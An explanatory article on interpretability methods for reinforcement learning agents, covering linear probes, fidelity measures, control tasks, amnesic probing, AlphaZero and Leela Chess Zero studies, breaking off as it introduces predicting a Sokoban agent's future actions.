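# Auxiliary networks trained on a reinforcement learning agent's activations to link what it perceives to what it does

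## Activations, auxiliary networks and what makes an explanation faithful

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a video game frame or a robot's sensor readings, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and sometimes a reward. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the function that gives its probabilities over actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights but doesn't show what each one does.

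Finding out why such an agent turned left at a given moment is much harder than measuring how well it plays, because its weights aren't labelled with what they represent. One approach is to record the agent's activations, the numbers a hidden layer outputs while the agent acts, and train a second, auxiliary network on them. Depending on its training, the auxiliary network identifies facts about the environment, predicts what the agent will do later, or reconstructs the activations in a form that people can read. The aim is an explanation such as "the agent turned left because it had detected a ghost ahead".

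Auxiliary networks usually score well, but a network with enough training data can find patterns in activations that play no part in the agent's choices. Most of the difficulty is showing that the agent relies on what the auxiliary network found, which a high score alone does not establish.

### From observation to activations to action

Cut the agent at one hidden layer, and it becomes two functions:

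h = f(o)  and  a = π(h)

Here o is the observation, h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, often a few hundred numbers, and a is the action. The function f covers the layers up to and including the chosen one, and π covers the layers after it. π gives probabilities, and the agent either draws an action from them or takes the most likely one. If h includes every activation in the chosen layer, the observation can affect the action only through h, which makes h a natural place to look. An explanation must then establish what information h contains about the environment and which parts of that information π uses to choose the action.

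Many agents also have a memory, because one observation rarely shows the whole environment state. A robot that saw a key two rooms ago has to carry that fact along. For such an agent the activations depend on the previous activations as well:

hₜ = f(oₜ, hₜ₋₁)  and  aₜ = π(hₜ)

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz set up their agent in essentially this way in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022). In their notation, the memory can be either a recurrent network's state, which the agent overwrites at each step, or a transformer's growing list of encoded past observations. Memory makes the activations more interesting to study because hₜ may hold facts that oₜ lacks.

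### How researchers train the auxiliary network

The procedure hardly varies from one study to the next:

1. Freeze the agent's weights and let it act for many episodes.
2. At every time step, save the triple of observation, activations and action.
3. Attach a label to each triple. The simulator can supply facts about the environment state, and the rest of the recording can supply what the agent did later.
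4. Train the auxiliary network to produce the label from h alone.
5. Test it on episodes that it did not see in training.

The last step uses new episodes because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If frame 200 is in the training set and frame 201 is in the test set, the auxiliary network can score well on frame 201 by memorising frame 200.

The fourth step needs a precaution if the agent is still learning. To train a neural network, software calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would alter the error, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The auxiliary network's error depends on h, and h depends on the agent's weights, so by default the gradient passes back through h and training changes the agent too. The layer would then drift towards activations that make the label easy to read. To prevent this, researchers stop the gradient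 at h. As Roy and colleagues point out, many projects let it through on purpose, because the extra task can help the agent to learn useful activations. This is a reasonable way to train an agent, but the inspection is no longer neutral, because the auxiliary network changes the activations it is reading.

What goes into the label is a concept, meaning a property with a name that people understand. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, defines a concept as a function from inputs to a fixed set of values: every chess position, for instance, maps to the number of rooks left on the board. The usual tool for reading a concept is a linear probe,

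p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of learned weights with one row for each value of the concept, and b is a list of learned offsets. Each row multiplies the activations and sums the result into a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A row of W is also a direction in the space of activations. When a linear probe succeeds, researchers often take that direction as the agent's representation of the concept.

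The argument for such a simple probe is that it can compute little by itself, so its success should come from the activations. Some researchers instead use a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with a hidden layer, which can also detect properties that the agent encodes nonlinearly. An autoencoder needs no labels. It compresses h into a code and learns to reconstruct h from that code.

### Why each half of the link is easy to fake

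A network trained to predict the action a from the activations h will reach nearly perfect accuracy, but it explains nothing. The agent's policy π already maps h to a, and a copy of π is as unreadable as the original. Predicting the action explains something only if the prediction has to pass through a form that a person can follow, such as a handful of named concepts or a short decision tree.

The step from observation to activations fails in a different way, because the observation leaves traces in every layer, including details irrelevant to the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from that layer. An agent whose activations still contain most of the image will appear to "represent" whatever a researcher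 probes for.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that a probe could detect a property in a network almost equally well whether or not the property had been useful in training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks they used only past-tense training sentences, so tense could not help with any judgement. They then probed for tense on ordinary sentences, where guessing scores 50%. In their simplest model, the probe scored 82.2% when tense had been useless in training and 82.4% when the model had been trained on the same amount of mixed data. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

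### Fidelity

When researchers replace the policy by something readable, they first ask how often the substitute picks the same action. That share is its fidelity. For N recorded states, with g as the substitute,

F = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(sᵢ) = a(sᵢ)]

where a(sᵢ) is the agent's action in state i and the bracket counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, used this measure on two Atari games, with decision trees and regressions as the substitutes. Their results are a good warning against reading too much into it. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression matched one agent in 82.9% of states and still played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree matched its agent in only 54.7% of states and scored slightly higher than the agent did. A plausible reason is that states are not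 equally important. Most moves in a maze are forgiving, and a substitute can get them right while failing at the few junctions where the ghosts are.

The same thing happens outside games. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in those outputs. But the network accounted for 87% of the variation in real costs, while the formula fitted to its outputs accounted for only 67%, less than the 78% for a linear formula fitted directly to the data. The network's advantage over the linear formulas lay in the 8% of variation in its outputs that the first formula missed.

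Fidelity also needs a baseline. If an agent goes forward in 80% of states, the rule "always go forward" has a fidelity of 80% but doesn't explain any of the agent's choices.

Fidelity has a second meaning in this literature. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes studies that delete the pixels or time steps an explanation marked as critical, then measure how far the agent's performance falls. A bigger fall counts as higher fidelity. This test interferes with the agent and has little in common with counting matched actions.

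### Correlational and causal faithfulness

A probe output such as "the door is open" doesn't name an action, so its fidelity is undefined without a rule for what an agent should do when a door is open. Roy and colleagues proposed two measures for such outputs in an experiment where they trained an agent to act on its own decoded beliefs.

Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which the agent's behaviour matches the auxiliary network's report when nobody intervenes. For example, if the report is that the agent believes the target is in the red room, a faithful report would be followed by the agent going there. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour changes to match the report when someone alters it. It can be measured by changing the reported value from "red room" to "blue room" and counting how often the agent then heads for the blue room.

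An ordinary decoder, which turns activations into a richer output such as a sentence or an image, cannot produce a report that is causally faithful in this sense. The report is computed from h but is not an input to the agent, so editing it cannot change the agent's behaviour. To run the causal test, a researcher can feed the report back into the agent, as Roy and colleagues did. The alternative is to edit h itself, for example by pushing the activations along a direction found by a probe, as later work did with an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

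### A door and a lamp

A toy case shows how much these measures can differ. An agent in front of a door goes forward if the door is open and waits if it is closed. One unit of its hidden layer is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed, and π depends only on that unit. Another unit records whether a lamp on the wall is lit. The lamp matches the door (lit when open, dark when closed) in 90% of states.

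Suppose the recording has 1,000 states, with the door open in 500 of them. The lamp is lit in 450 of the open states and 50 of the closed ones. A researcher who hasn't considered the door trains a probe for the lamp. The probe is right in all 1,000 states because the lamp unit encodes whether the lamp is lit. Its output also matches the agent's action in 900 states, so "the agent goes forward because the lamp is lit" looks like a strong explanation with a few exceptions. But when the researcher flips the lamp unit in every state, the probe's output flips each time and the agent's action never changes.

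| Measure | Door | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement between report and action | 100% | 90% |
| Actions that change when the unit flips | 100% | 0% |

Counting how often the report and the action agree after an intervention can misstate the lamp unit's influence. Flipping the unit makes them agree in the 100 states where lamp and door disagreed, which gives 10% agreement. Setting it at random gives 50%, because a random value matches the door half the time. Neither number reflects any influence on the action. It is better to count the actions that change or to compare the result with chance, as Roy and colleagues did using the level expected from random messages.

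In the toy example, each unit represents only one thing. In a real agent, the representations of the door and the lamp would be spread over many units and would overlap, so an edit meant for one would disturb the other. Researchers have developed a set of controls for this reason, and the lamp is a useful test of what each one can detect.

### Probing the raw observation and an untrained network

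The easiest control is to train the same probe on the observation instead of the activations. If the lamp is always the same bright pixel, a linear probe can decode it from the image as easily as from h, and the agent's layers have contributed nothing. If the lamp moves around the image and only the probe on h succeeds, the agent's layers have helped extract it. For an agent with memory, the fair comparison is a probe on the recent observations together, since hₜ depends on all of them.

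A second comparison uses a network with the same architecture and random weights. Random layers scramble their input but pass much of it on, so a probe can often read facts from a network that has learned nothing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend this baseline for every probing study. Ravichander and colleagues ran a related check. Their models started from word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text. When they trained the models again from random word vectors, the accuracy of the tense probe on the simplest model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Most of the information about tense had come from the pretrained vectors, and training on the task had added little.

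Both comparisons concern where the information comes from, so they can't show whether the agent uses it. The agent depends entirely on the door, for example, even though the door may well be readable from raw pixels too.

### Control tasks

Another worry is that the probe itself has learned the answer. Hewitt and Liang tested for this with control tasks. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. ELMo's activations don't encode these random tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

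A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP did nearly as well on random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

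The control can also change a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have led in accuracy partly because individual words are easier to recognise there.

An agent's observations have no vocabulary, so the idea needs some translation. The random labels should attach to whatever the probe might memorise, such as a room, a square on a grid or a time step. Two recent papers on language models and other sequence models suggest how to do it:

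- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the chain, so a probe could do well by working out the position alone. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Against the shuffled labels all 50 of the main probes kept an advantage, on average 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1.
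- *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps the labels of whole sequences, as if episode 12 received the labels of episode 40. On a task where guessing scores 0.5, the control probes stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, and the real ones reached at least 0.9997.

Swapping labels between whole episodes seems to suit agents better, because it preserves the labels' timing and removes only their connection to what happened in the episode.

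*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using control tasks as that baseline. A control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas "love" in real English can be a noun or a verb. The best model for a control task is therefore a pure memoriser, and the task bears little resemblance to language. The objection is fair within limits. Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise, and a low value shows that a score is hard to interpret, not that the property is absent. Selectivity also doesn't help with the lamp, because information about the lamp is present in the activations and a linear probe for it is highly selective.

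### Removing the information

To find out whether the agent uses the lamp, someone has to interfere with it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to delete a property from the activations and watch what happens to behaviour. For a property with two values, a probe gives one direction w, and deleting it means subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

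One deletion is seldom enough, because a new probe may find the same property in another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore train a probe, remove what it found, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common value. They then run the rest of the network on the cleaned activations.

Any damage to h might hurt performance, so they also remove the same number of random directions and compare the results. The deletion may also have removed other properties, so they give the network back the true value of the property, retrain its output layer and check whether performance recovers.

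Their experiment tested BERT, a language model that predicts words. Before any deletion, BERT correctly named about 94% of the words when they were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
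| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entity | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of phrase | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Part of speech strongly affects the predictions. Phrase boundaries, which a probe identifies with about 85% accuracy, don't matter at this layer, and removing them slightly improves word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to the predictions. Six is a small sample, but a probe's score can't replace a test of whether the model uses the property. The row for grammatical relations is less convincing than it looks, because removing 738 random directions damages the model almost as much.

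The lamp example exposes a weakness in the method. Deleting the lamp unit once leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, which is correct. But the procedure continues until a new probe can do no better than chance, 50%, and a probe can still predict the lamp from the door unit with 90% accuracy. The next round therefore deletes the door unit. The agent can no longer tell open from closed, so its behaviour collapses and the lamp appears to be essential. In a layer of several hundred units, the random check would miss this mistake because removing two random directions would hardly affect the agent. The other check catches it, because the agent recovers only to 90% when it is given the true state of the lamp and its output layer is retrained. The BERT experiment has a similar shortfall. Restoring the deleted grammatical relations brought word accuracy back only to 73.78%, about 20 points below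 where it started, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that the deletion had also removed unrelated features.

More careful deletion helps only up to a point. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two newer techniques that should remove the target property more precisely. But as long as the door can be read perfectly, the lamp can be guessed from it with 90% accuracy, so any method that makes the lamp unreadable has to damage the information about the door. The solution is to collect states in which the usual link between door and lamp doesn't hold, which in a simulator often only requires switching the lamp by hand.

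The opposite error is also possible. If the agent held two copies of the door's value and π could use either, deleting one would change no action, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores doors. Barez and colleagues warn that in amnesic probing generally, unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that information goes unused, because a redundant copy or another route through the network may preserve it. *Refit the Probe* makes the same point about single deletions in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Barez and colleagues also describe a complementary test, activation patching, which takes the part of h that the probe reads in one situation and inserts it in another. Moving the door's value from an open-door state into a closed-door state would send the agent forward into the closed door, while moving the lamp's value wouldn't change its action.

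## Reading facts about the environment: a room-exploring agent and AlphaZero

In two early studies, teams that included DeepMind researchers trained auxiliary networks to read facts about the environment from an agent's activations. The first agent explored a room full of objects, and the second was AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Neither study included an intervention, so both are mainly evidence about what the activations contain.

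### An agent that visits objects

Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, put their agent in an L-shaped room in a 3D simulator. For each episode, the simulator placed between 2 and 20 objects at random. The objects came in ten colours and 50 kinds, such as chairs, teddies and rubber ducks (the paper calls the kinds "shapes"). The agent received a small first-person image at each step and could walk, look around and pick things up. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it reached each object, and once it had visited them all, the rewards became available again. Each episode lasted 900 steps, or 30 seconds. The reward did not depend on an object's colour or kind.

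The agent's memory was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with two layers of 256 units. Das and colleagues compared three ways of training it:

- The plain LSTM agent learned from the reward alone.
- The CPC agent (CPC|A in the paper, for action-conditional contrastive predictive coding) also had a prediction task. A simulation network started from the agent's memory, received the agent's next actions, and had to distinguish the frame that really followed from frames taken at random from elsewhere.
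- The SimCore agent had a simulation network too, but had to generate the future frame itself, pixel by pixel.

The gradient from the prediction tasks did flow into the agent, so training pushed its memory to hold whatever helps predict future frames, including what the objects look like.

### Asking the memory questions

The auxiliary network in this study is a decoder that answers questions in English. It is a second LSTM that starts from a copy of the agent's memory instead of the usual blank state. At each of 12 steps it receives an encoding of the question, and then it gives probabilities over one-word answers. Das and colleagues trained it on correct answers from the simulator and stopped the gradient at the agent's memory, so training the decoder could not make the agent remember colours. One decoder covers many properties, whereas earlier work needed a separate probe for each.

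They also trained two agents for comparison. One received blank images, which shows how often a decoder can answer correctly by guessing from the question alone. They let the decoder's gradient through to the other agent, so it trained on the questions as well as the exploration. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of an episode, with an example for each type of question.

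| Question | Blank images | Plain LSTM | CPC | SimCore | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the red object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What is the colour of the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Are there as many red objects as blue ones? | 49 | 53 | 50 | 56 | 51 |
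| Are there as many tables as chairs? | 70 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 76 |
| What is the red object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What is the colour of the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All questions | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The scores in the other columns only make sense when compared with the first. SimCore's 73% on comparing tables with chairs is barely better than the 70% from guessing. Its clearest successes are on colour and shape, including the colour of an object near another one. The agent trained on the questions was meant as an upper limit, but SimCore beat it on whether an object exists (72% against 60%). Das and colleagues suggest that learning many kinds of question and the exploration task at once may have forced some trade-offs.

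This decoder can compute much more than a linear probe can, so some of the accuracy may come from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. Das and colleagues varied the number of steps the decoder ran for. Accuracy with SimCore's memory rose as the steps increased from 1 to 12 and then fell, but no number of steps raised accuracy above chance with the plain LSTM agent's memory. This is good evidence that the memories themselves differ, though the 72% figure depends partly on the choice of decoder.

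Das and colleagues could reconstruct a top-down map of the room from the CPC agent's memory with less error than from the plain agent's, so the prediction task had added some information about the room. But none of the CPC variants they tried improved the answers to the questions. In a second simulator, with a rectangular room, six objects per episode and the same training settings, SimCore again did best and the other two agents were about equal.

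### Memory or current sight

If a decoder names the colour of a chair while the agent is looking at it, this shows only that the image reaches the hidden layers. Das and colleagues therefore scored the answers at the last step of the episode. The agent's policy was trained to visit objects and never trained on the questions, so the agent had no tendency to finish in front of the object that the question was about. The final frame often won't contain the answer, and a decoder that still answers correctly must be using information the agent stored earlier.

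One correct answer proves little, because the object may be in view or the decoder may guess well. The argument depends on accuracy over many episodes, which was 72% for shape, compared with 4% when the images were blank. A decoder trained on the last frame alone would have been a more informative comparison, since it would show how many of those answers require no memory. Questions about the number of blue objects are more convincing, because the agent usually has to combine several views to count them. Even so, the agent need not remember far back, because the agents visited every object more than once in 30 seconds and may have last seen the chair a few seconds earlier.

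### New combinations

The decoder could also have memorised particular pairings, such as a pattern of activations that goes with "blue table". To test for this, Das and colleagues held some combinations out of training. For example, the decoder might train on questions about a blue car and a green table, with questions about a blue table appearing only in the test. It did worse on the held-out combinations than on its training questions but well above chance, so it must have learned to read colour and shape at least partly separately. Das and colleagues describe the evidence that the agent also stores them separately as only circumstantial. That caution seems right, because the decoder could be what separates them.

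### Does the exploring agent use these facts?

The accuracies don't answer this, but the rewards offer a hint. All three agents explored well, and the two with prediction tasks collected the most reward. Of those two, the decoder could read colours and shapes only from the memory of the one that wasn't trained with CPC. The CPC agent therefore apparently explored better than the plain agent for some reason other than storing those facts in a form the decoder could read.

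SimCore might still use colour, for instance to tell visited objects from unvisited ones. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the agent's memory so that the decoder's output changes from blue to green, then watch where the agent goes. Without such a test, the simplest explanation for the colour information in SimCore's memory is that predicting pixels requires it. The exploration policy may or may not use that information.

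The plain LSTM agent fails on colour and shape but beats the blank-image agent by 10 and 14 points on the counting questions, possibly because the total number of objects matters for the reward. Rewards return only after the agent has visited every object, and remembering the total would also help it guess how many are blue. This is speculation, but it suggests looking for the facts an agent uses among those its reward depends on.

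### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate v of the game's result (the value). The search uses both to try out lines of play before the program moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined the network without the search in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021; revised journal version 2022). AlphaZero interested them because it had never seen a human game, so any human concepts in its network could not have been learned from human data.

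The concepts in their study are numbers calculated from a position. One concept equals 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many others come from the hand-written evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, which has separate scores for material (the pieces each side has left), king safety, mobility, threats and other features. The researchers added 116 more concepts.

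The network's main part has 20 blocks, which they count as layers, and each outputs 16,384 activations. For every concept, layer and saved stage of training they fitted a linear probe to 100,000 positions from human games, choosing w and b to minimise

(1/N) · Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁

where zₙ is the list of activations for position n and cₙ is the concept's true value. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights and so pushes most of them to zero, which forces the probe to rely on few activations. (For yes-or-no concepts the probe's output passes through a function that turns it into a probability.) They scored the probes on 30,000 further positions by

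r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − ĉₙ)² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²

where ĉₙ is the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. The split was by position and not by game, but with 160,000 positions in all from 100,000 games, near-duplicates should be rare.

McGrath and colleagues plot the scores over layers and training steps in what they call a what-when-where plot. Each plot includes two controls, the raw input (layer 0) and a network with random weights (training step 0). A third control, with random numbers as labels, scored zero everywhere. The positions stay the same throughout, so a rise in the score must come from the network. Since everything the network computes derives from the input, a rise means that the layers have put information already in the input into a form that a linear formula can use.

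### What the probes found

Probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score, which sums up who is winning, during the first 16,000 of a million training steps. From 64,000 steps on, they predicted it with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run produced similar plots. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that the bishop pair became clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

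Some probes predicted whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. Their accuracy rose with depth throughout the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search.

For other concepts, such as threats and the difference in piece counts, probes of well-trained networks did best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed them. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or they may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

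Low scores are hard to interpret here. Concepts about pawns scored especially badly, and McGrath and colleagues point out that the penalty on weights may be the cause, because a position usually has many pawns and a sparse probe can't use information about all of them. The errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme errors of the layer 10 probe for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 where the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such captures in its search, so its evaluation can leave them out, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to have already taken them into account. The probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's score, but where it failed, its output may have reflected the network's own assessment.

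### From concepts to the value estimate

Up to this point the study concerns only the step from position to activations. McGrath and colleagues then turned to an output. They tried to predict the network's value estimate from a short list of concepts with the formula

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

where c is now a list of concept values for one position and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, like v itself. They fitted new weights at each stage of training, again on 100,000 positions.

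When the regression used only differences in piece counts, the weights for AlphaZero's evaluation settled after 128,000 steps near the values in chess manuals, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. A second regression used six of Stockfish's scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In the journal version, the weights for material and space (control of territory) were distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from 32,000, when the probes' scores for them also rose sharply. In the 2021 version, material emerged at 16,000 steps and space emerged late. The two accounts may be compatible, since a weight can differ measurably from zero long before it is large, but the exact step counts are not very reliable.

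A probe might find king safety in the activations of a network whose evaluation doesn't depend on it. Unlike a probe, the regression shows that the evaluation rises and falls with king safety when the other five scores are held fixed. Probes could read imbalance, Stockfish's score for how well a side's pieces combine, from early layers but not from the last one. Consistent with this, imbalance's weight in the regression stayed close to zero.

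But the regression uses concept values that Stockfish calculates from the board, not the network's activations. It is a readable substitute for the value output, with the same limits as the substitutes for a policy. Even though material on the board predicts v and a probe can find material in the layers, the network may not compute v from the activations that the probe reads.

### Why correlated concepts limit the regression

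Chess concepts tend to be correlated. A player who wins a queen gains material, mobility and threats at once, so it is hard to determine by regression which of them should get the weight.

The door and the lamp show how this goes wrong. An open door, a lit lamp and a step forward are each coded as 1, and their opposites as 0. The agent steps forward exactly when the door is open, and the lamp matches the door in 90% of states. An ordinary least-squares regression of the action on the lamp alone gives the lamp a weight of 0.8, although the lamp has no influence on the action. If the regression also includes the door, the door gets a weight of 1 and the lamp 0. Including several concepts at once therefore helps, but only if they include the one that influences the action. If the lamp and the door matched in every state, no regression could separate them, because weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1,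 or 0.5 each would fit equally well.

In the regression on piece counts, the queen's weight includes the value of whatever usually comes with an extra queen. The six-concept version removes only some of this confusion, because AlphaZero may rely on properties that Stockfish's programmers never wrote down. Repeating the training doesn't solve the problem either. McGrath and colleagues' confidence intervals from three training runs show that the weights are stable, but a misleading weight would also be stable, because the positions contain the same correlations between concepts in every run.

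They acknowledged that their methods measure correlation, not causation, and explained why interventions are awkward in chess. Suppose that a queen shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen to safety changes the concept "the opponent's queen can be captured", but it also puts the king in check and changes much else about the position. Editing the activations avoids the need for a new position, but it may push the network into a state that it never reaches in play, where its output means little.

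Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the co-authors, provided some independent evidence. Before he saw the other results, he compared games between versions of the network from different stages of training. The version at 32,000 steps had beaten the one at 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed to the earlier version's crude evaluation of material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he thought the main difference was in king safety. This order fits the regression results, and he based it on the moves played. But many abilities were improving at the same time, so his comparison can't isolate the effect of any one concept.

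### What later work on game-playing agents added

An obvious way to supplement a probe is to put the agent in a situation where it loses unless it acts on the concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this for AlphaZero agents that play Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), while McGrath and colleagues were working on chess. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One of the nine concepts Lovering and colleagues tested is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. For each concept, they trained probes and built 100 test boards. On a bridge board, the opponent attacks the bridge and the agent loses unless it replies correctly.

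By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win, but in 25% of the tests it still wasted moves on dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. The probes also did worse on these cells, so probe accuracy and play roughly matched across concepts. However, play on the test boards began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to the search, which finds the good moves before the network learns them by imitating it. Early in training, then, a probe on the network couldn't detect why the agent played bridges correctly. The researchers acknowledge not having shown that failing to recognise a pattern on a given board leads to a mistake on that board.

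In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without using labels or a list of human concepts. They kept the ones they could teach to another AI agent, then had four leading grandmasters study example positions. Teaching a concept is a stricter test than reading it from activations, because the concept has to be useful to a player.

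*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) includes two checks that Das and colleagues lacked, applied to learned simulators, which descend from SimCore's prediction task. On Atari games, a linear probe on raw pixels failed to locate the ball, with an R² of −1.31, worse than always guessing the average position. Probes on the simulators' activations did far better. Shifting one simulator's activations along the probes' directions also changed its predictions, nearly in proportion to the size of the shift (correlation of at least 0.96). However, these were predictions of the game rather than an agent's choice of action.

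*Prism* (2026) does link concepts to actions. It describes a Go agent that must assign each state to one of a set of learned concepts before it moves. Overriding the assigned concept changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. A second experiment replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a particular concept was active. The win rate fell by 9.4 points for the most common concept, active in 33.0% of states, and by 48.2 points for another, active in only 15.4%. The second experiment is weaker evidence that concepts affect moves, because random moves do damage wherever good moves matter, whether or not the concept helped choose them. Since the concepts are part of this agent's design, we can infer little from these results about an agent built without them, such as AlphaZero.

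The closest work to a causal follow-up on AlphaZero is *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine trained in the same way, without its search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) gives the size of the version they used as 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. They used activation patching, copying the activations for one square from a slightly changed puzzle (with a piece removed, for example) into the network's run on the original. A few squares had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct move, including the square the player would move to on the following turn of the solution. McGrath and colleagues' probe for checkmate threats had hinted that such a network looks ahead, and the patching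 showed that information about future moves influences its choice of the present one.

A computation can influence an agent's move without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy would choose if the network stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the policy ranked the correct move first at some middle layer but preferred another move by the end. Patching gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, so the look-ahead was working. The later layers had shifted towards safer play, and when the researchers steered the activations against that preference, the network found the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles. In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move its policy chose. A regression that fitted those value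 estimates perfectly would therefore have favoured the correct move almost every time and failed to predict the move the policy chose.

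## Predicting an agent's later actions from its hidden state

In the Leela puzzles the value estimate favoured one move while the policy chose another, so knowing how a network evaluates its position isn't enough to predict what it will do. A more direct approach is to use the agent's later actions as the labels. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried this on agents that play Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto target squares without trapping them against walls. They wanted predictions that people could act on. If a monitor predicts that a self-driving car is about to run a red light, someone can stop the car even if no one knows why it was about to do so.

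### The prediction task

Chung and colleagues recorded trained agents as they played, then trained a deep network to estimate

P(y | oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation, aₜ is the action the agent has just chosen, and y describes the next five steps. In standard Sokoban the observation shows the whole board, so it is also the environment state. They used two versions of y:

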